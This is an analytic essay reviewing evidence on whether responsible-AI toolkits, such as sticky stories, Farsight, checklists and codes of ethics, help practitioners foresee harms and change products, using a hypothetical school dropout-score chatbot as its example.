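On the chatbot team, a fairness checklist would help the person who found that the score misses half of the poorer early leavers. It might hurt the person who thinks teachers shouldn't see a score at all, because a colleague could reply that the product has passed its ethics review. The evidence on both sides is mostly interviews, but a checklist plausibly helps with the worries it lists. A toolkit's maker can reduce the harm by including an item on whether the product should exist, as the 2020 checklist does. Widder and colleagues doubt that a printed disclaimer is enough and suggest adding randomness, as their game does with its cards.

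Regulation is the best supported of these replies, at least as a way to get money and attention. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite existing or expected laws to persuade their leaders, and that companies wrote policies and created jobs before some of those laws took effect. Privacy shows the same pattern. It was the main concern developers raised in the earlier studies, when European and Californian privacy laws already applied to their work, and it ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities.

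Legal pressure doesn't guarantee good work. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, which already had laws on privacy or discrimination, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff the support or expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues call this danger "symbolic compliance". They cite Edelman's research on American companies, which responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct, even where little else had changed. A law that only requires the chatbot company to file a form could have the same result. Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk.

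A university scheme gives some idea of what happens when an ethics review has real authority. Before receiving a grant, researchers had to submit a statement on the ethical and social risks of their AI project and work through it with a panel. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) reports that 58% of the researchers who answered surveys or interviews felt the process had influenced their project's design, and that all of them were willing to go through it again. These are their own impressions, and a grant applicant is in a different position from a product manager with a launch date. But the researchers also asked for more help with reasoning about ethical problems, so they felt the lack of tools even though their institution had made ethics review a condition of funding.

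## Whether toolkits help people notice more harms

A toolkit is useful to people who want help, like those grant applicants, only if they notice harms they would otherwise have missed. It should also work for people who would never ask for help, but researchers seldom learn much about this group because people who volunteer to test an ethics kit tend to care about ethics already.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) focused on "non-champions", practitioners who don't already promote responsible AI at work. To reach them, the researchers invented the "sticky story", a short, alarming account of harm that a language model writes about the reader's own product.

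### Templates that data scientists skipped

The researchers originally planned to help improve the templates, checklists and audits of a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI practices. Between April and November 2023 they observed three meetings of the governance team that ran the effort, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a member of that team worked with a data scientist. They took more than 50 pages of notes in about 22 hours of observation. They also interviewed two champions and three data scientists, and talked informally with two developers.

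The data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her current task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use them only if someone made her. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

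The governance team coached staff, explained the goals and followed up on progress. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage was partly to blame, because staff had heard so much about bias by race and gender that they saw no problem in a product that involved neither. That is a guess, and client deadlines, which came first for these teams, may also have contributed. The researchers observed a single organisation, mostly in meetings, and weren't allowed to record.

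### How to write a sticky story

In one of the stories, David is the only employee who uses his building's accessibility lift. The company's maintenance software learns that the lift gets little use and delays its repairs in favour of busier lifts. The lift breaks down with David inside during the annual shareholder meeting. The press reports the breakdown, and investigators find the same neglect in dozens of other buildings.

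The researchers want to challenge an assumption, in this case that maintenance software raises no ethical questions. They checked how often their stories had five qualities taken from *Made to Stick*, a book about why some ideas are memorable. They compared these stories with ordinary ones of similar length that the same model wrote from a single prompt.

| Quality | What it requires | Sticky stories | Ordinary stories |
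|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | A harm the reader would not expect | 78% | 35% |
| Concrete | Details such as named roles and visible behaviour of the system | 100% | 2% |
| Severe | Serious or widespread harm | 99% | 68% |
| Relevant | A clear link to the reader's work | 89% | 98% |
| Diverse | A range of people and harms (distance between story titles, where higher is more varied) | 0.156 | 0.098 |

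The figures cover 120 stories of each kind about 15 applications, such as voice assistants and demand forecasting. One weakness is that OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote most of the stories and judged them. However, a researcher who rated 30 more stories mostly agreed with its judgments. The sticky stories were slightly less relevant because some were too dramatic to relate to.

The system needs a description of the product, its purpose and a typical use. It then works in eight steps:

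1. It starts from a fixed list of harm types, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. The model lists stakeholders, including some whom the team would probably overlook.
3. It suggests characteristics for each, such as age or ethnicity.
4. It writes a story for each combination of harm and stakeholder.
5. It writes new stories, using the earlier ones as examples of what to avoid.
6. The software groups similar stories into ten clusters and samples from the five smallest, where the unusual ones are likely to be.
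7. One model makes the stories more concrete and severe while another checks the result, for up to three rounds.
8. The model picks the two most severe stories.

For the homework chatbot, an ordinary story might warn that the dropout score could be less accurate for poorer pupils. A sticky story might be about a girl who inherits her brother's laptop. He is still logged in, so the chatbot adds two years of his missed assignments to her record. Her dropout score rises, the school moves her out of the top maths set, and she finds out why only when a college rejects her. The school then discovers forty more pupils with second-hand laptops.

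### The experiment with 29 practitioners

The researchers advertised the study as being about how people evaluate machine learning, to avoid attracting only champions of responsible AI. They screened 291 replies, partly to remove people with a strong interest in responsible AI, and recruited 31 participants. A fault in the tool spoiled the data for two of them.

Each participant thought aloud while doing two tasks from Microsoft's impact assessment template on their own real project. In one task, they looked for harms in how the system allocates resources or opportunities. In the other, they looked for ways it might stereotype, demean or erase people. Everyone did one task without stories. For the other task, the researchers randomly assigned people two ordinary stories or two sticky ones, and they could ask for more. The averages are consistent with groups of 13 and 16 people.

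| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms named in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New subcategories in second task | 0.54 | 1.88 |

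Nahar and colleagues write in their introduction that people with sticky stories spent ten times more time identifying harms. Their results show that these people spent twice as long, and the tenfold figure doesn't follow from the averages. The introduction also says they found five times as many new categories, which is close to the 4.5 times in the results.

The differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers adjusted for first-task results, task order, experience, awareness of responsible AI and prior support for it. If the kind of story made no difference, a gap in time at least this large would appear in fewer than one in 1,000 experiments. For the gap in new categories, the figure is about one in 5,000.

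The size of the gain is less certain. A category counted as new only if the person hadn't named it in the first task, and the sticky group had named fewer, so it had more left to find. Across both tasks, people named about 2.2 categories each with sticky stories and 1.5 with ordinary ones. That gain of roughly 40% is useful but much smaller than a factor of five.

The scoring may also have favoured the sticky stories. The researchers took the stories' harm types partly from a taxonomy in *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), and they used the same taxonomy to sort the harms that participants named. Participants could therefore get credit for discovering a type of harm they had read about in a story. The time figures include reading and arguing with the stories, and one participant spent 31 minutes on five of them.

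The ordinary stories were also a weak comparison, since only 2% were concrete. The results show that vivid stories about someone's own product work better than bland ones, but not that they work better than a good scenario by a human writer. Because everyone first did the task without stories, the experiment can't separate the effect of having any story from the effect of practice.

### Whether the stories reached people who didn't care

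Some of the best evidence comes from individual participants. Six people named no harms in the first task. The five who then read sticky stories all added harms, while the sixth read ordinary stories and left the section blank again. One man working on software that generates code said he didn't really believe in responsible AI, and spent two minutes on the first task. He called a sticky story "very implausible", but then admitted that his system might work worse on code from programmers who don't use English.

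The researchers used the sessions to sort the participants into five profiles: two who rejected responsible AI outright, six who approved of it but did little, seven who followed their company's rules, nine who knew little but were willing to learn, and five champions. The champions mostly engaged with whichever stories they saw. The others tended to skim the ordinary stories and think harder about the sticky ones.

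This pattern fits the theory, but the numbers are too small to confirm it. Five champions are too few to tell whether the stories helped non-champions more. Both of the people who rejected responsible AI got sticky stories, so there is no one to compare them with. Nahar and colleagues also counted expressions of surprise as a sign of critical reflection. Of the 17 people who showed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 had read sticky stories, as one would expect from stories meant to surprise.

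Even the participants who were not champions had agreed to spend an hour on the study for a $35 gift card, while a researcher listened. The data scientist who skipped the fairness section, by contrast, had other work to do, and no one was asking for her thoughts. Sticky stories in a compulsory template might hold her attention, but this experiment is only modest evidence that they would.

### AHA!, BLIP and Farsight

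Nahar and colleagues built on earlier tools that also used language models or real incidents to prompt reflection. In *AHA! Facilitating AI Impact Assessment by Generating Examples of Harms* (2023), Buçinca, Pham and colleagues present AHA!, which lists possible harms to different stakeholders, based on a description of a planned AI system. *RiskLens* (2026) describes ExploreGen, which suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU AI Act.

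BLIP collects online articles about the bad effects of digital technologies, then summarises and categorises them. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) found that computer scientists who used this catalogue considered more consequences, and more varied ones, than those who relied on what they already knew or searched online. In a second study, which had no comparison group, six researchers each found several consequences relevant to their own projects, in less than 15 minutes on average. Real events are harder to dismiss as far-fetched, but like Deon's list, the catalogue leaves out harms that haven't happened yet.

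The test of Farsight is more informative about whether people learn anything. Farsight runs inside the program where people write instructions for a language model. A sidebar shows possible uses and misuses of the new application, along with reports of related incidents. The user can then open a diagram that branches from uses to stakeholders to harms, and add, edit or delete any of them.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight on 42 Google staff, mostly software engineers and product managers. Fourteen used Farsight, fourteen used a lighter version without the diagram, and fourteen used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harms modelling exercise with a list of 20 kinds of harm. Before using any tool, each person had ten minutes to list possible harms from software that summarises emails. Afterwards, each did the same for software that summarises articles, again without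 a tool.

People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms the second time, and those who had used the lighter version listed 3.0 more. Those who had used the guide did not improve. Nobody had a tool during the second test, so participants thought of the extra harms themselves rather than copying suggestions. But they took the test straight after using the tools, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether the effect lasted.

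The people with the guide did change in a way that a count of harms would not show. Before the exercise, most participants started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more people in all three groups started from who would use the software and how, although the shift was largest with Farsight. One participant realised that the first list had been mainly about protecting the company.

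### What a count of harms can show

Suppose one engineer on the chatbot team writes that the score may be wrong about pupils who were ill, pupils who changed schools and pupils who share a laptop. A colleague writes only that teachers may give up on pupils with high scores. The engineer has listed three harms and the colleague one, but the two may tie if the researchers count categories instead. The colleague's worry may be the most important of the four, because it would remain even if the score were perfectly accurate.

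Nahar and colleagues counted categories because people often list near-copies of the same harm. But a new category isn't always a likely or serious problem. A team with forty possible harms and a launch next month has to decide which ones to ignore, and a longer list makes that harder.

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the harms. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated 989 harms for likelihood and severity, without knowing which tool had produced each one. Neither rating differed significantly between the tools. This could mean that the extra harms were as good as the others, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but the raters agreed so little that their ratings could easily hide a real difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For one harm, damage to a journalist's reputation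 from a wrong summary, three raters gave likelihood scores of 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

The raters were also specialists, and four had co-written the paper. A pupil with a high dropout score might well rank the chatbot's harms differently. Wang and colleagues accept that affected people would ideally do some of the rating.

These counts can't show what share of a product's harms people found, because nobody knows how many harms a real product will cause. Someone who names four may have found nearly all of them or missed the worst. Kaur and colleagues could calculate the share of faults people found in their dataset because they knew which faults it contained.

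Far-fetched items are a problem in a final list, but they can be useful as prompts. For a maths tutor, Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers might use it to explain complicated investments to their victims. Some participants found this relevant and others found it silly, while one said that even a wrong suggestion helped them think beyond the obvious uses. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of their paper, report that people often rejected a sticky story and then used it to find a more realistic problem in their own project.

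Researchers can study what people say instead of counting harms. Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Responsible & Inclusive Cards*, using an online deck of 106 questions about a technology's history, stakeholders, impacts and possible remedies. The software assigns each question to a named player, who can answer it, pass or open it to the group. The researchers ran five one-hour workshops with 21 volunteers at a multinational technology company and changed the cards after each workshop. They also interviewed two employees with disabilities about accessibility.

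While playing, one team realised that some of its clients couldn't follow slides in English and decided to translate them. Another worked out how to ask users whether they would like to be involved in a project. One participant said they had never thought of the team as stakeholders in its own technology. Details like these are more informative about a session than a count, but there was no comparison group, and an hour of open discussion might have turned up the same points. The teams also got through only four to 13 of the 106 questions, so their comments aren't evidence of how well the full deck covers possible harms.

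### Whether AI-written prompts replace reflection

People can easily rely on a language model instead of thinking for themselves. In the sticky stories experiment, a participant with ordinary stories asked whether they could copy and paste the most relevant one. Another wrote only that the harms were those in the scenarios. Nahar and colleagues saw such copying only with ordinary stories. Sticky stories may discourage it because a reader who finds a story strange has to work out whether it could really happen.

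Wang and colleagues considered the same danger when they designed Farsight. Software that is easy to use attracts busy people, but people may reflect more when it slows them down and requires effort, which is partly why the team added the diagram. They conclude that the full version was more effective than the lighter one on every measure, but their figures are mixed. The full version did more to make people think about those a product affects indirectly and about harms that lead to further harms, but people who had used the lighter version gained slightly more in the unaided test. Making users edit the model's suggestions may therefore improve the kinds of harm they think of without increasing the number.

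A model can also narrow what people look for. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the question of which categories of harm different models can come up with, and in what proportions. If a model writes vividly about discrimination but rarely about slow changes in how teachers treat pupils, a team may list more harms and still miss the slow ones. Nahar and colleagues (2026) warn that models may favour dramatic, familiar harms and leave out gradual ones. The final step of their method, which picks the most severe stories, could make this worse.

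A newer model than GPT-4o could probably write more believable stories, so fewer readers would dismiss them as impossible. Readers might also be more tempted to copy the harms in them, since polished and plausible harms seem to need less checking.

Alarming people has drawbacks too. Some of Farsight's users felt anxious about harms they didn't know how to prevent, and one warned that people have a limited "empathy quota". Nahar and colleagues expect readers to grow numb to extreme stories, and recommend pairing these stories with practical options. It would make sense for a product team to open the first meeting on a new feature with a sticky story, then have people write their own lists of harms before the model suggests any more.

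### Ethical OS and the Markkula tools

None of these experiments tested Ethical OS or the Markkula tools, so their results may not apply to either kit. The Ethical OS scenarios are often surprising and severe, but every team reads the same fourteen. A data scientist who thinks responsible AI has nothing to do with lift maintenance could read a scenario about faked video and still think so. If relevance matters as much as Nahar and colleagues believe, a facilitator should rewrite a scenario around the team's own product.

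Farsight's written guide is the closest comparison to the Markkula questions about whom a product affects. People who used it once, alone and for up to 25 minutes, did not name more harms afterwards than before, though some started to think about different people. That is a little discouraging for any kit made up of printed questions. But Vallor's tools are meant for groups to practise with over months, and a single session can't show whether a habit has formed.

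A company could test either kit fairly cheaply. It could choose an older product that its staff don't know and whose harms are now well documented, and give several teams its pre-launch description. Half the teams would use the kit, and the other half would spend the same time in open discussion. The company could then count how many of the documented harms each team predicted, and repeat the test with a different product six months later.

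## Whether toolkits change what gets built

A team that predicts more harms may still release the same product. The chatbot team could list forty ways the dropout score might hurt a pupil, agree that several are serious, and launch on schedule without changing anything. Toolkit makers want to prevent this, but very few researchers have checked whether the kits do.

### What evaluators have measured

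Between October and December 2022, Berman and colleagues searched for tools and for published evaluations of them. They started with 243 tools and removed those that practitioners could not use directly, such as bare formulas and lists of principles, and some that were obsolete or irrelevant. From the remaining 145, they chose a varied set of 27, along with 37 publications about them. The 27 include Consequence Scanning, Judgment Call, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, but not Ethical OS or the Markkula kit. For seven of the 27, the researchers found no evidence that anyone used the tool.

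The table shows how many of the 37 publications used each method. Some used more than one.

| Method | Publications |
|---|---|
| Workshop | 9 |
| Worked example | 7 |
| Survey after another activity | 7 |
| Illustrative case study | 4 |
| Interview in which users think aloud | 3 |
| The makers' own experience of the tool | 3 |
| Survey on its own | 3 |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) | 2 |
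| Focus group | 2 |
| Other interviews | 2 |

Nearly all of this work tests usability. Only four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness directly. Two study "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. A third, on the game Judgment Call, claims that the game has a "societal impact" because it helps people explore ethical questions. The fourth, on the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, acknowledges that user-focused tests capture only part of what makes a project succeed. As Berman and colleagues describe them, none of the four compares products made with and without a tool.

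Four out of 37 is not a reliable estimate for the whole field, because the researchers selected tools for variety and read only English publications. Companies may also have tested tools without publishing the results, but a team choosing a kit can't use those.

### Four gaps in the evaluations

Berman and colleagues identify four ways in which these evaluations fail to reflect the tools' purpose. The most basic is their focus on usability. Many kits aim to interrupt people's habits, and a kit that is pleasant to use may not do that. In one evaluation, an automated fairness tool saved users time compared with an interactive one, so a test of convenience alone would have favoured it. But the evaluators warned that its users might understand less because they explored less.

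Evaluators also tend to check whether a tool fits the way teams already work. The makers of one software kit wanted people to use it "within their existing workflow having to write little or no code". A tool that fits is easier to adopt, but the existing workflow may be the problem. The chatbot company could easily add a five-minute form to its release meeting, because by then the design is finished and nobody expects to change it.

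Evaluations described as "real world" are also often quite artificial. Several used public data from the 1994 US census or records for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Participants often came from the evaluators' own company or from computer science courses. Students working with old census data don't face the launch deadlines or pressure from managers that practitioners do.

Finally, most evaluators study one person working alone. In one study, researchers told each participant to act as the team's decision-maker and gave them a notebook of analysis, supposedly by a colleague. That tests whether people can read an analysis, but it leaves out the argument a real team would have. The chatbot's data scientist, for example, would have to persuade a product manager who could refuse.

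Medical researchers distinguish between efficacy, whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, and effectiveness, whether it works in ordinary practice. Most experiments on ethics kits test efficacy at best.

### Evaluations since 2022

Newer research follows much the same pattern. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, all published by August 2025, most used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, three used contextual inquiry, and two were controlled experiments. The review covers only peer-reviewed studies of AI work in industry, so it leaves out experiments on students alone and on other kinds of software, but two experiments is still a very small number for six years of research. Deng and colleagues want researchers to stop listing the same problems and start testing remedies in real workplaces over long periods.

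Recent evaluations of reflection tools mostly rely on users' self-reports. *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to help developers reflect on their design decisions. On average, developers rated it 4.74 out of 5 for helping them consider other perspectives and 4.68 for deepening their reflection, although at least one gave it the lowest score for the latter. Developers could give the tool high ratings and still write the same code. Seo and colleagues also relied on self-ratings, from students. The sticky stories experiment provided stronger evidence because it counted the harms that people named, but it ended before anyone could change a product.

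### The steps from a session to a harm avoided

Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down a tool's "theory of change", a series of causal statements about how using the tool leads to the result its makers want. Evaluators can then test each statement separately. For an ethics kit, the chain looks like this:

1. The team holds a session.
2. Someone raises an issue that the team would otherwise have missed.
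3. The team, or whoever is in charge, decides to do something about it.
4. The released product is different as a result.
5. Someone avoids a harm because of the difference.

The process can fail at any step. An engineer on the chatbot team might point out that illness looks like truancy in the attendance records, and the product manager might agree to separate the two. But the team may be unable to make the change if schools don't record the reasons for absences. Even if the team does make it, teachers may continue to expect less of any pupil with a high score.

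The losses at each stage also compound. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 teams use a kit and 60 of them raise a serious issue they would have missed. If half of those teams decide to act, and half of those decisions survive until release, the kit has changed 15 products. A kit could therefore help most teams notice problems and still have a modest effect on the products people buy.

Most of the favourable figures for kits cover the early steps between using a kit and changing what gets built. Ethical OS courses reached 10,000 people, which shows that sessions took place. The experiments with sticky stories and Farsight are evidence that some tools help people raise more issues. There is much less evidence about the later steps.

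### What happens to decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code influenced the ethical decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

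The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other half only that the company had strong ethical standards. All the participants then considered eleven dilemmas, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

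The two groups did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The researchers still found no effect when they excluded two students who had barely looked at the background page.

In one dilemma, developers could either download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals in each group chose to stay late, which left little room for a code to increase the share of cautious answers. The comparison group had also heard that ethics was important to the company, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics.

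The study was also small. With about 50 professionals in each group, the test for a single dilemma could reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful effect. NC State (2018) quotes Murphy-Hill's careful summary that the team was "unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions.

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, cite this result in arguing that ethical guidelines don't influence professionals by themselves and that the industry needs regulation. One experiment on one code is weak support for a claim about guidelines in general, though there may be good reasons for regulation. Research on codes in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions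 when they had a code, and others that found no significant effect.

The result applies even less directly to a guided exercise. The researchers gave participants an already identified problem and two ready-made answers. In a Consequence Scanning meeting, people have to find the problem in their own product, hear what their colleagues know about it and come up with a remedy, and they leave with tasks. A kit could help with all of this even if reading a code has no effect on anyone.

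The result does apply to kits that people use like codes of ethics. If the chatbot company prints the six Markkula lenses on a poster and expects better decisions, it is relying on the kind of influence that McNamara and colleagues did not find.

The researchers did find one difference among the students, on a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that reduced a car's pollution only during official tests. When the researchers asked afterwards about news stories, 19 students mentioned the scandal. None of them had been willing to write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and some may just have learned that Volkswagen got caught. But the finding fits the idea behind sticky stories, that a concrete case can affect people more than a principle does.

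The Stanford scheme that made ethics review a condition of AI research grants gives some evidence about real decisions. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year, in which a panel from several academic fields reviewed 41 proposals and the funding programme kept the final decision. All the large proposals and 29% of the small ones had at least one further round of discussion with the panel. The paper illustrates the process with an imagined AI system for keeping students in education, which might learn to concentrate on those who are easiest to keep. The researchers could respond by bringing in an expert on marginalised students and testing how well the system works for different groups.

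The best sign that reflection can affect a decision is that 58% of researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design, although no comparable group went without the review. A kit that the chatbot team uses voluntarily would probably have less influence, because no money depends on it.

### What happens to products

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that examined what people built. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from details in a job application. Around 80% of the engineers were on a university course, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then ran the algorithms on data from 20,000 people whose real test results they knew.

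They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- One group got training data with realistic gaps in whom it covered.
- Another got data without those gaps.
- A third got the flawed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps.

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic rather than less biased. Among engineers given the technical paper, those who understood its advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow it. Overall, that group's algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

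The reminder is a reasonable proxy for a single checklist item, but not for a long discussion. It changed the product, which is encouraging, but it did not have the effect one would expect from a reminder about bias. Checking only whether engineers had taken the warning seriously would not have revealed this.

The flawed data caused most of the bias, and the engineers in this trial could not choose their data. On the chatbot team, a manager would probably have to agree to pay for attendance records that separate illness from truancy, so a kit that reaches only the engineers may be aimed at the wrong people. Each engineer in the trial worked alone on an assignment, without managers or colleagues.

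The best recent figures on what happens after someone raises an issue come from academic publishing. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The study traced 446 of these to later public versions and compared each pair to see what the authors had done about the concern. The last column of the table gives an invented equivalent for the chatbot.

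| Change after the flag | Papers | Share | What the chatbot team might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 | 49% | Launch the score as planned |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% | Add a paragraph about fairness to the brochure |
| Procedures, methods or both | 76 | 17% | Stop using private messages to calculate the score |

In some of the 76 papers with substantial changes, authors removed details that could identify people, introduced consent or added safety tests. But in 83% of cases the authors left the procedures and methods in question unchanged.

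Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. A product team could easily do the same by promising a fix in the ethics meeting and forgetting it once the organiser moves to another project.

The 17% figure may overstate or understate the effect of flags. Some authors would have made the changes anyway, and there was no comparison with papers that reviewers had not flagged. But the figure also excludes authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, as well as accepted papers, whose authors may have had more reason to satisfy the reviewers. Flags also differ from toolkits. A flag usually comes from one reviewer out of three to five, after the authors have collected their data and run their experiments, whereas a team can use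 a kit before it has built anything.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors should have to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. A company could do something similar fairly easily by keeping every unresolved issue attached to the product until someone records a reason for closing it. If the chatbot's product manager left, the next one would still see that nobody had dealt with the wrongly flagged pupils.

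None of these studies followed a product far enough to find out whether anyone avoided harm. This is very hard to measure because the harm may be rare or take years to appear, and nobody can observe how the unchanged product would have affected the same people.

### A trial large enough to answer the question

A trial could still settle whether kits change products. A large company could randomly assign half its new projects to use a kit and compare the two groups. The main measure would be the share of projects in which the team made a documented design change for an ethical reason before release.

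Assume that 20% of projects would make such a change without the kit, and that the company would consider the kit worthwhile if it raised the share to 35%. The 20% is a guess, but it is close to the 17% of flagged papers with substantial changes. The 15-point gain is the same as in the earlier example, in which 100 teams used a kit.

The size of the trial depends on two more choices. The usual significance level of 5% means that a useless kit would appear to have an effect in one trial out of twenty. A power of 80% means that the trial would detect a real rise from 20% to 35% four times out of five. The standard formula uses the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 for these choices, and the average of the two shares, 27.5%:

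n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.275 × 0.725) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65)]² ÷ (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 138

The company therefore needs about 138 projects with the kit and 138 without it.

It would be better to assign whole departments than individual projects, because a team without the kit might pick up its questions from colleagues who have it. But projects in the same department share managers and habits, which makes their results more alike, so each extra project adds less information. If each department has ten projects and the correlation between projects within a department is 0.05, the company needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many projects. That is about 200 projects, or twenty departments, on each side.

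Four hundred projects is a lot, and detecting a smaller effect would take far more. A rise from 20% to 25% would require about 1,100 projects in each group, before allowing for departments. Few companies could run such a trial alone, although several could share one. A small trial that found no effect would not show that the kit was useless.

The comparison group should spend the same amount of time in an open discussion of the product. One student told Seo and colleagues that "Just having the chance to discuss ethics" had made them more aware of ethical issues. If an open discussion works as well as the kit, the company doesn't need the cards. A third group that carried on as usual would show whether meetings help at all, but would add another 200 projects.

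Relying on documented changes could bias this design. Consequence Scanning produces a log, so teams that use it may record changes that other teams make without writing down why. The kit would then appear to change products when it had only improved record-keeping. To avoid this, every team could fill in the same short record of design changes and reasons, whether or not it used the kit. Assessors who didn't know which teams had used it could then compare the original plan with the released product and sort the changes as Nishi and colleagues did, so that a new paragraph in the brochure would count less than a change to the score. They should also count cancelled projects, since dropping a harmful product may be the best result a kit can have.

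The company should include every project it assigned to use the kit in its analysis, even if the team skipped the session. Teams that skip it are likely to have the tightest deadlines or the least interest, so if they were left out, the results would mostly reflect teams with the time and interest to use the kit.

A change may also make a product worse. If the chatbot team shows pupils their scores, this counts as a success in the trial, but it may discourage some pupils. Berman and colleagues suggest involving the people affected in deciding what counts as effective, and warn against relying on a single measure. In education, for example, critics complain that tests of learning can end up measuring how good pupils are at taking tests. A panel of pupils, parents and teachers could judge whether each change to the chatbot was an improvement. For products that make predictions, assessors could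 also compare error rates between groups, as the chatbot's data scientist did.

A company that plans to give the kit to everyone could still test its effect at little extra cost by introducing it to a few departments at a time, in random order, and comparing those that have it with those still waiting.

### Value that a trial would miss

Some people will object that judging toolkits by changes to the product misunderstands what reflection is for. Vallor holds that people become wiser through years of practice, and an engineer may use what she learns on a different product at another company. A trial that ends at release would miss that. It would also record no change for a team that examined a worry carefully and found good reasons to keep its design, even though the team had used the kit as intended. A company arguably also owes it to pupils to think about them before it scores them, whatever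 it then decides.

Each of these points has some merit. A longer trial that followed engineers to their next projects could partly address the first. The second is harder to address because an outsider can't always tell a careful decision to change nothing from a lazy one. No trial could refute the third, because it doesn't depend on results.

Toolkit makers promise better products. The makers of Ethical OS want companies to fix products before they spread, and in Vallor's examples one company shelves a risky product and another suspends a harmful feature. These are claims about what companies build and release, so researchers can test them in a trial.

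Sessions also take staff time that the company could spend interviewing pupils or improving its attendance data. It may not need a trial to justify an afternoon session held for its employees' benefit, but if it tells headteachers that the sessions have made the dropout score safer, it should be able to show them what changed in the score.
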